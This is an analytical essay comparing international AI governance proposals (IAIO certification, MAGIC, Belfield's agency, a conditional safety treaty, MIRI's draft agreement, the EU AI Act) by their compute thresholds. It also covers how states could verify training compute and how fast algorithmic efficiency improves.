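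Flying has become safer. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, which uses a different count, reports that fatal accidents on scheduled flights fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. It is hard to know how much of the long-term improvement comes from audits, which ICAO credits only alongside other causes, including better technology.

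### Who enforces aviation standards

ICAO publishes scores but leaves penalties to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards and gives each country one of two ratings. Airlines from a Category 1 country can serve the United States and sell seats jointly with American carriers without limitation, according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024). A Category 2 rating means that the country's laws are inadequate or that its authority lacks something essential, such as trained inspectors. Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can ban a Category 2 country's airlines from operating in the United States. Usually, though, the airlines keep their existing flights but cannot add new ones or form partnerships with American carriers.

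The FAA has given the lower rating to some close US partners. It downgraded Israel in 2008 and restored its rating in 2012 after a new review (Claims Journal, 2012). Pakistan received a Category 2 rating in July 2020 (FAA, 2020). Mexico lost its Category 1 rating after a reassessment from October 2020 to February 2021 (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*). These cases are some evidence that the FAA can make unfavourable technical judgements about friendly countries, although three examples cannot rule out political influence in other cases.

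The threat works only on countries that want access to the American market. The FAA assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so or share flights with American carriers. Since 2013 it has removed inactive countries from its list, including those that have had no such services for four years (FAA). The IAIO would depend on large markets in the same way, and Trager and colleagues would let states run their own rating programmes beside it. In aviation, a rich importing country assesses other countries against international standards and penalises those that fall short. The IAIO would have to persuade such importers to trust its judgement instead of their own.

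### Shipping and finance

In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits its member states but cannot enforce the results. Ports enforce them instead, and can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls out of compliance with important standards. Ships that call at a non-compliant country's ports may also face expensive inspections and delays elsewhere. Trager and colleagues quote the IMO's description of the economic consequences as "serious and far reaching" but give no figures for how many states comply.

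A well-known weakness of shipping regulation is that owners can often register a ship in a country with which they have little connection, and some countries compete for that business. AI developers could similarly look for the most lenient certified regulator, so the IAIO would have to set its minimum standard high enough that the choice of regulator made little difference.

The FATF has the strongest compliance figures. It assesses countries against 40 recommendations and places those with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries were in compliance by 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Ho and colleagues write that many states that are not full members also adopt the standards because they consider it in their own interest.

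Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess and that scholars disagree about how effective the FATF has been. A country can adopt every recommendation while criminals find new ways to move their money. The IAIO would face the same difficulty, and perhaps a worse one, because catastrophes are rare. Twenty years without a catastrophe might mean that certification was working, or only that no developer had yet built a sufficiently dangerous model.

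Broader evidence supports attaching trade penalties to an agreement. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, who found that most international treaties fail to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance do much better.

### Objections to certification

Inspectors can check an aircraft when it lands, but AI can cross a border as a file, answer questions over the internet from a computer abroad, or be built into another product. A bank's customers can't tell where the model that reads their loan applications was trained, and the bank may not know either. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to keep evolving. They also mention ways of marking digital goods, and audits like those that trace certified timber from the forest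 to the shop. These methods could help an honest company prove where its model came from, but a dishonest one could remove the mark, and a customs officer would have little chance of noticing.

Restrictions on chip exports are more believable, but an uncertified country could still run a copied model without buying many chips, and the restrictions would barely affect a country that makes its own chips.

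Leading states might also go easy on themselves. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving places on the IAIO's board for states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those states would also carry out their own inspections and have technical knowledge that the auditors lacked. The IAIO would therefore know least about the leading firms, whose governments would help to run it. According to figures Trager and colleagues reproduce, the United States produced 16 significant machine-learning systems in 2022, the United Kingdom eight and China three, so a few national regulators would oversee most frontier development.

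Trager and colleagues try to balance this by giving seats to technical experts, civil society and states without frontier firms. States that distrust the IAIO's judgement could also make their own assessments, as the FAA does. Both measures would help a little, but neither would let an outsider see what happens inside Northern Compute. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared nuclear inspection with an elevator company's regular checks. He said a sign stating that the owner had inspected the elevator might not carry "the same credibility". They use the comparison to support monitoring small states' firms on request, but it seems to apply at least as well to large states, which would inspect their own firms under this plan.

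Trade law is a smaller obstacle. The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries, but they allow measures necessary to protect life or health and actions that a state considers necessary for its essential security. To decide whether a ban was necessary, a WTO panel would weigh the importance of its goal, how much it helps to achieve that goal, how much trade it restricts and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the controls would probably pass if they reduced the risks. Having an international body set the standard would help, since WTO rules on technical barriers rely heavily on international standards. They note that lawyers disagree about whether existing trade law covers AI at all.

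Their answer is most convincing for a body with a narrow subject. A government could plausibly defend a ban as protection against engineered pathogens. It would find it much harder to justify excluding Fairhire's hiring tool because a regulator neglected Northern Compute's licence, since banning only Northern Compute's model would be an obvious milder measure. Trade law thus gives the designers of a certification scheme a reason to limit its subject as well as its level, and some later schemes combine certification with a compute threshold.

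Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few important markets could set off a cascade under the stronger version, in which certified countries must impose the trade bans. The agreement might shrink to the weaker version, in which each country chooses whether to impose a ban, "if it survived at all". The main protection is that a country that leaves loses access to the other members' markets.

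That loss would deter most countries, but a country with a huge home market and plenty of chips could bear it most easily. The United States is the clearest example, since its companies own most of the world's AI compute. If it left, the remaining members could still refuse products that contained American AI, but by then many of their own companies would depend on those products.

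## Dividing authority by a compute threshold, late 2023 to 2026

The IAIO plan used 10^24 FLOP only to illustrate what a national licence might cover. From late 2023, other proposals used compute thresholds to decide who has authority over a training run and whether anyone may carry it out. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed these proposals and found that regulation would begin at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, depending on the proposal. The European and American rules they compared begin at 10^25 or 10^26. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore need no permission under one proposal and break international law under another.

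### One permitted builder

Miotti and Akash Wasil first published *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) in October 2023, hoping to influence the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit. The paper sorts AI development into three tiers. Above a "moratorium threshold", only an international body called the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) could develop AI. Below a lower "danger threshold", MAGIC would have no role. Between the two, a company could train a model if it convinced a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would certify these regulators, most of which would be national.

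Miotti recommends a moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT, but gives no figure for the danger threshold. He and Wasil also drafted a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). According to Scholefield and colleagues, the treaty sets a threshold of 10^21 FLOP and has its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. If 10^21 FLOP is also the danger threshold, the middle tier covers a thousandfold range.

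The missing number matters because companies might be unable to get approval in the middle tier. A company there would have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", rather than the regulator having to show that the model was dangerous. The company might have to prove that it understood how its model reached conclusions, or that defeating the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Miotti takes this approach from nuclear power, where American regulators set a numerical limit on the extra cancer risk that a reactor may impose on its neighbours. But he admits that AI experts do not know how to supply such evidence. A strict regulator would have to refuse every application, which would in effect ban models above the danger threshold. A lenient one would accept ordinary risk assessments, which is roughly what the paper criticises companies for offering voluntarily.

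MAGIC's subject is about as narrow as the one OpenAI's founders chose, since both concern existential risk, but its powers are far greater. It would set both thresholds, certify the regulators and run the world's only laboratory above the cap, as if the IAEA inspected everyone's reactors and also owned all the large ones. Miotti wants a single laboratory so that its researchers can take their time, with no competitor to race against. An obvious weakness is that nobody outside MAGIC would have the authority or the experience to check its work.

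Governments and MAGIC would also have a "kill switch", meaning a rehearsed procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. In one suggested drill, officials imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets users commit highly dangerous cyberattacks, and they have OpenAI withdraw the product for a few minutes. Checking a limit on training would not require the power to withdraw a product in everyday use, although a government facing such an attack would certainly want it.

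Under the timetable, one major country would adopt a national cap and a kill switch and then draft a treaty. Most of the leading AI powers would sign it within a year of the summit, but governments did not keep to this schedule.

### An agency behind national regulators

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, begins with national law. Governments would apply extra scrutiny to training runs above about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times Miotti's cap and more than any developer had yet used. They would raise the threshold over time so that it still covered only a few companies. A developer above the threshold would notify its government before training, describe its security, report its large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Later, the developer might also need the regulator's approval to train and release the model. Smaller runs would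 need no advance notice, but the regulator would still test the resulting models before release.

An International AI Agency would harmonise these national regimes and monitor compliance with shared standards. It would start with light monitoring, checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would then monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that conceal what the chips are computing. It would send inspectors into data centres last, if at all. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not agree its model text on inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

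Unlike the IAIO, this agency would monitor firms and computing facilities and might inspect them itself, though Belfield treats this as a difference of degree. National regulators would keep the power to authorise or refuse a training run, so he divides authority by function as well as by size.

The penalty comes from a separate treaty, which he calls the Secure Chips Agreement and models on the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards. These chips go out of date within a few years, so stockpiling them would not protect a country for long. This penalty is much better targeted than the IAIO's ban on products containing AI. If the regulator in Northern Compute's country failed an audit, Northern Compute would lose its supply of new chips, but Fairhire could keep selling its hiring software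 abroad. By Belfield's figures, the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made.

Withholding chips has little force against a country that cannot buy them anyway. American export controls already deny them to China, and Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. He argues, reasonably, that the agreement would at least let China regain access by accepting verification. But an agency of allies would be verifying the countries with the least reason to suspect one another.

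Belfield expects the agency to supervise only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, but he gives it a wide mandate. He wants it to promote the benefits of AI as well as control the risks, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. He also expects national evaluations to examine "societal impacts" alongside dangerous capabilities, and an agency that harmonised whole national regimes could easily end up setting standards for those impacts too. He describes IAEA safeguards as covering the safety of nuclear plants, so his agency would have binding powers over safety that the IAEA lacks.

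He acknowledges that his plan assumes the most capable models will continue to need the most computation. He writes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms made that untrue.

### A treaty without a number

After their review, Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that leaves the choice of compute threshold to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would also decide what counts towards the threshold and could add other measures.

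Once a model crossed the threshold, institutes would audit it during development, with access to some or all of its internal workings, and accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models, which the IAIO plan leaves out, as well as civilian ones, and it would have to include the United States and China. It would make no exception for an international laboratory like MAGIC.

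A mistake in the threshold does less damage than a mistake in a cap. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models go through an unnecessary audit, whereas a cap set too low stops them altogether. The institutes can therefore start cautiously and adjust.

But the treaty then depends on the institutes' judgement, and it is unclear which institute's would count. The most revealing tests need security clearance and deep access to a model, and an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues say institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. If Northern Compute's home institute passed its model and a foreign institute, with less access, thought the model dangerous, no provision would settle the disagreement. The proposal's summary gives an international network of institutes authority to pause development, but the detailed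 provisions leave enforcement to states. China is a further difficulty because in early 2025 it had no official safety institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

Security verification by an international body is almost optional in this scheme. Scholefield and colleagues say only that inspections by an international institution "may be beneficial" because they might make states less suspicious of one another.

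The treaty also covers more than it first appears to. The unacceptable risks include loss of control, malicious use and "other malfunction risks", and the paper's introduction lists unreliability and bias among the risks of malfunction. Under a literal reading, an institute could stop Northern Compute's training run because the model was biased against women. The proposal is mostly about extreme risks, so this is surely not its purpose, but a negotiator would still want a narrower phrase.

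### The draft agreement against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains full draft articles for the strictest of these schemes. The institute is a nonprofit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft's only purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades. For legal purposes, it defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

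Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Without the second limit, a developer could keep improving one of the large models already in circulation.

Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance and give inspectors access to all its code and data. One American and one Chinese inspector at the training site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The commentary on this article contradicts it by describing the tier as "reporting but not approval". Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train what they liked. The draft also allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, some of them above the main limit.

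A Coalition Technical Body would run the system. It would maintain a list of approved training techniques, monitor runs in the middle tier and order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. An Executive Council would oversee it. The United States and China would be the Council's only initial members, and each would have a veto. If delay would create a security risk, the Technical Body's director could change the FLOP thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This is a practical way to update a number in a treaty, but it lets two governments control a limit that binds everyone else.

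The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose that size to fit the training limits. They calculated that 16 such chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

It also restricts research, which none of the schemes described so far would do. Article VIII covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training across scattered computers, approaches to AI outside machine learning, and the design of better AI chips. The Technical Body would sort this research into two classes. It would monitor "controlled" research, while each state would have to forbid "banned" research, including teaching, funding or publishing it. Work on specific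 applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted.

To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and track where people with relevant experience live and work. Scher and colleagues expect this to be manageable because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

They call the research restrictions unwelcome but necessary. Past improvements in algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. A treaty that limited the size of training runs but not research would have to lower its thresholds every year to keep up, and would eventually have to regulate home computers.

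These provisions require far more than counting chips, because enforcing a research ban means investigating what people have been thinking about. Scher and colleagues find precedents in American nuclear secrecy law, which treats certain information as restricted from the moment someone creates it. They acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

### The European Union's division

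The European Union already splits authority over AI between a central body and national ones. Its system is the only one compared here that is in force, though a global treaty could not easily copy it because the EU is a union of 27 states with shared courts. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has exclusive power to supervise the makers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most uses of AI. The Commission would therefore supervise Northern Compute, and a national authority would supervise Fairhire, whose recruitment software the Act classes as high-risk. Most duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect.

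The Commission supervises general-purpose models on both sides of the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold does not mark the boundary between these authorities. A developer whose model is above the threshold has more obligations than other developers and must evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

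National authority ends where a model becomes general-purpose, and generality is a matter of degree. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model able to generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are two months old, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them.

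The European split puts both catastrophic risks and some everyday harms under the Commission. Makers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission enforces both duties alongside those on systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. If Northern Compute built a recruitment tool on its own model, the AI Office could supervise the tool too, and a complaint about hiring bias might go to Brussels. But the Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would give an international security body some of its hardest work.

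The Commission's role suggests that a central body with the staff to examine large models tends to become a convenient place to send other questions about those models. European governments have accepted this among themselves after decades of sharing other powers. The United States and China are much less likely to accept it from each other.

### Four training runs compared

The table applies each scheme to four runs in which a civilian company trains a new general-purpose language model. The two middle runs are about the size of the runs that trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4, according to figures from Scher and colleagues and from Belfield. The largest matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

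| Scheme | 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | A MAGIC-certified regulator if the run exceeds the danger threshold, which has no number; otherwise national law alone | MAGIC only; companies may not train | MAGIC only; companies may not train | MAGIC only; companies may not train |
| International AI Agency (2024) | National regulator | National regulator | National regulator | National regulator, with the agency monitoring compliance, unless governments have raised the threshold |
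| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | Unknown until the institutes set a threshold | Unknown until the institutes set a threshold | Unknown until the institutes set a threshold | Very probably the safety institutes, with states enforcing any pause |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence (2025) | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; the Technical Body monitors | Banned, unless the Technical Body grants an exception | Banned, unless the Technical Body grants an exception | Banned, unless the Technical Body grants an exception |
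| EU AI Act (in force) | On the line between national authorities and the Commission | The Commission, with general duties only | The Commission, with added duties for systemic risk | The Commission, with added duties for systemic risk |

The schemes differ most in how they would treat a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MAGIC would reserve it for itself, and the 2025 draft would forbid it to almost everyone. The Commission would ask for documents and a copyright policy, while Belfield's agency would leave the run to the developer's own government. Models of about this scale are not rare, since Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

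The schemes come closest to agreement on the largest run, which would receive some kind of special scrutiny under all of them. States that wanted to start with what the plans have in common could first agree on rules for runs of that size. But such an agreement alone would not achieve what Miotti or Scher and colleagues want, because they think dangerous models may need much less computation.

### Narrow in purpose, wide in reach

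Of all these bodies, the one in the 2025 draft has the narrowest purpose, preventing a single event, but supervises the most people. If Fairhire, which has no interest in superintelligence, wanted to train a new hiring model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP (about five weeks on 16 H100 chips), it would first have to show all its code and data to inspectors from the United States and China. It could use only techniques on the approved list. The inspectors would not check whether the model marked women down, since that would remain a matter for the national regulator. The Technical Body could exempt hiring software as harmless, but only after examining it. Fairhire would then have both a national and an international regulator for a product that poses no threat outside the job market.

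Belfield's agency, by contrast, could cover security, safety, benefit sharing and perhaps social effects, but its compute threshold is so high that it would deal with only a handful of companies. The 16 chips that take a week to reach the draft's lower threshold would need about 200 years to reach Belfield's.

A government deciding whether to join either scheme would have to consider both what inspectors may ask and how many laboratories they will visit. The promise that an international body will deal only with catastrophe reassures people about what inspectors may ask, but the number of laboratories they visit depends on the compute threshold in the treaty.

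Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore propose a low limit on training compute, which leaves a margin for error. The limit is below the level at which they expected danger from the algorithms of 2025, so that governments would still have time to respond if a model turned out more capable than expected. They compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what the great powers already had and made them scrap dozens of warships.

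Better algorithms shrink that margin, which is also why Miotti proposes a low cap that MAGIC can revise. The research ban in the 2025 draft is meant to slow this process, so a state that objected to the ban would have to accept a lower threshold or a shorter-lived treaty.

Low limits on training may also mean less intrusion later. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what developers train, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require more invasive measures. Stopping early would let people keep using existing models with relatively light supervision. This is a good argument as long as those models are safe enough to leave running. In August 2025 the drafters judged that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers have since released considerably more capable models, so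 a treaty signed now would need a new judgement. Scher and colleagues warn that delay would weaken their plan.

Miotti argues that the vast majority of AI development uses far less than 10^24 FLOP, so a cap at that level would not affect most of the industry. That is probably still true by number of projects, but it is less true of the products people use, because many of them depend on a few large models. Stopping successors to those models would affect everyone who builds on them, including developers who are never inspected. The 2025 draft reduces this effect by allowing companies to continue running old models.

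A high threshold, by contrast, could leave dangerous models outside international oversight. Belfield's agency would not examine a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, so his plan works only if such models stay relatively harmless or national regulators handle them competently. He can defend the plan as a first step that governments might take.

The choice of number therefore depends heavily on how likely a reader thinks the worst outcome is. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and inspecting a hiring company's training run is a small burden by comparison. They concede that the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough in mid-2025 to agree, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A government that puts the chance of extinction far below 10 percent would probably not go beyond those measures.

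## Verifying training compute, and how well it marks dangerous systems

Any scheme with a compute threshold requires someone to find out how much compute a developer has used. Governments now mostly rely on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was accurate or whether the developer had reported every training run.

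An international body could hardly rely on states' own figures, because a state that suspected a rival of cheating would not accept them. Researchers have instead designed checks that start with the chips and work up to individual training runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm both that AI chips are being used as declared and that there are no large undeclared uses.

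### A register of chips

The body would begin with a list of AI chips that gives each one's type, owner and location. New chips would go on the list at the factory, and owners would report every sale or move. This is feasible because so few companies make the parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for example, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. (Barten also co-wrote the conditional AI safety treaty.)

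Chips that companies have already sold are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were all Nvidia H100s and someone ran them as one cluster, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day. Such a cluster would be extremely hard to hide, but the register would still start with many chips missing.

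Finding a chip's owner is also easier than finding the chip. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

A complete register of chips would show how much computing power each company and country has, which some governments would consider a military secret. Models, data and customers would stay private because the register would not show what the chips are doing.

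### Reports from data centres and cloud providers

Many developers rent their computing power from cloud providers, whose billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use such records to work out what type of job a customer is running, such as training a model or answering users' questions, and how much compute it takes. Providers could do this without reading the customer's code or data, but they would need that access to find out what data a model was learning from or whether its developer had run a particular safety test.

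Ansari reports that software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the customers in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are.

The records also don't show exactly how much compute a developer used. Suppose Northern Compute, the hypothetical developer, rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days, so its bill shows 24 million chip-hours. At the chips' rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second, that is at most 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In practice the chips might run at 40 percent of that speed, for a total of about 3.5 × 10^25. If the treaty's limit were 5 × 10^25, the bill would not show whether Northern Compute had exceeded it. The body could ask for more detailed records, or it could apply the limit to the maximum possible compute, which would be simpler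 but would penalise companies that use their chips inefficiently.

From reports of this kind, the body learns who is carrying out a large training run, when, and roughly how large it is. This information would be valuable to competitors, so the body would have to guard it. There is also a conflict of interest, because several leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply in these cases, but a company's reports on itself or its best customer are a weak check.

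### Inspections

Inspectors would therefore visit data centres and compare the chips they find with the register. They could also leave behind cameras and meters for power and network traffic. A power meter shows that a cluster is busy, but inspectors could not tell from it alone whether the cluster is training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

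Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter system, in which every AI chip covered by the agreement sits in a monitored facility and inspectors initially have continuous access. Operators would switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to prevent violations at the sites inspectors know about. Inspectors would learn a good deal about a building's layout and security, but they would not need to see the contents of a model.

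Hidden sites are the bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. This figure comes from one analysis, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed every site below it, though only a handful were that small. Intelligence agencies may do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They conclude that as compute thresholds are lowered, the search for hidden sites will probably fail before any other part of verification.

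### Checking a training run

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what happened during a particular training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check this afterwards.

While a chip is training a model, its built-in software occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a short code computed from the snapshot. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from this code, but anyone who has the weights can check whether they match it. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.

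Later, an inspector picks chips at random from the register and reads their fingerprints. The developer must show which declared run each fingerprint came from. A fingerprint that matches no declared run suggests that the developer has hidden something. To test whether a transcript is genuine, the inspector has a trusted computer repeat short stretches of the training and checks that they lead from one saved copy of the model to the next. A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used. Inspectors can also use it to check compliance with other rules, such as a ban on certain training data.

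Shavit wants the inspector to learn whether a training run followed the rules without taking the developer's model, data or settings. The scheme does not cover consumer devices.

Random inspection works because a large run leaves traces on many chips. If a forbidden run used 10,000 of a million registered chips, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used. If the run used only 1,000 chips, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

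The scheme relies on chips that reveal any tampering and on a dependable test for forged transcripts. Shavit left the test to further research. His method also verifies only how a developer trained a model, so it would not detect someone misusing the finished model.

### How much of this works in 2026

Baker and colleagues expand the list of checks to six layers, meant to be largely independent so that each can compensate for failures in the others. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to intercept data passing between them and the other to measure signals such as power. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

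The layers that depend on people could start soonest, since none of them needs new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever ordered it. These layers are also the hardest to limit to security. A meter records only what its designers built it to record, but an employee who distrusts her company may tell an interviewer about anything, including bias in its hiring software. Narrowly scoped whistleblower programmes would help with this, which may be partly why Baker and colleagues recommend them. They expect that people could circumvent the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

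Ansari's assessment is similar. He rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature, including secure meters that count operations on the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia made them for debugging, and they offer little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, then another four years to get it into enough data centres. If they started today, a treaty could not rely on the meters until 2032 at the earliest.

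Verification is harder still because China and the United States would each have little reason to trust a monitoring processor designed in the other country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a partial solution, which is to record fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster without using any processor that both sides must trust. The method supplies raw evidence of how the cluster was used, but inspectors would still need other checks to establish whether that use complied with a treaty. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves a trace. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

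A body set up in 2026 could have a partial register, reports from cloud providers, visits to declared sites and some help from whistleblowers. These might be enough to detect a very large violation by a company, but probably not a careful one by a state.

Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could prove that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, somebody would still have to show that the limit addressed the danger.

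### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better model designs, cleaner data or better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less training compute. If it improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years.

Suppose a model first learns to do something dangerous after a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, another developer could reach the same capability two years later with 10^26 ÷ 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the developer would need 10^26 ÷ 6^2, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the threshold.

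The true rate is very uncertain. The standard estimate is about threefold a year, based on the first stage of training (pre-training) in models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates the rate again by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. Its result is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. It depends on the simplifying assumption that one number can describe how capable a model is.

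Another approach is to estimate the rate from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does this and arrives at about 3.5, but with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 37.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft agreement against superintelligence. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the paper measures how quickly the compute used in the smallest training run to reach each level of capability fell. It fell sixteenfold or sixtyfold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Taking other research into account, the author expects a reduction of about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and 200-fold.

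These studies do not all measure the same thing. MIRI includes post-training (the training that follows pre-training), the source of many recent gains, while the standard estimate leaves it out. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, meaning how little training compute others need to reach a level of capability that someone has already reached. This is more relevant to a treaty meant to keep an existing dangerous capability from spreading. But the highest figures are probably too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on popular tests, test questions leak into training data, and newer models often do more computation when they answer, which a measure of training compute leaves out.

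The table applies some of these rates to a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP. The last column gives the number of H100s that could complete the run in 100 days at their rated speed. In practice, a developer might need two or three times as many.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis for the rate | FLOP needed two years later | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | For comparison | 10^26 | 11,600 |
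| 3 times | Standard estimate for 2012–2023 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 |
| 6 times | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.8 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 20 times | MIRI's expectation for one year, extended to two | 2.5 × 10^23 | 29 |

The original run needs a data centre about large enough for satellites to find reliably. Two years later, even at the slowest of these rates, an equivalent run would fit in a data centre that satellites would probably miss. At MIRI's rate, it would need so few chips that no international inspectorate could realistically search for every cluster of that size.

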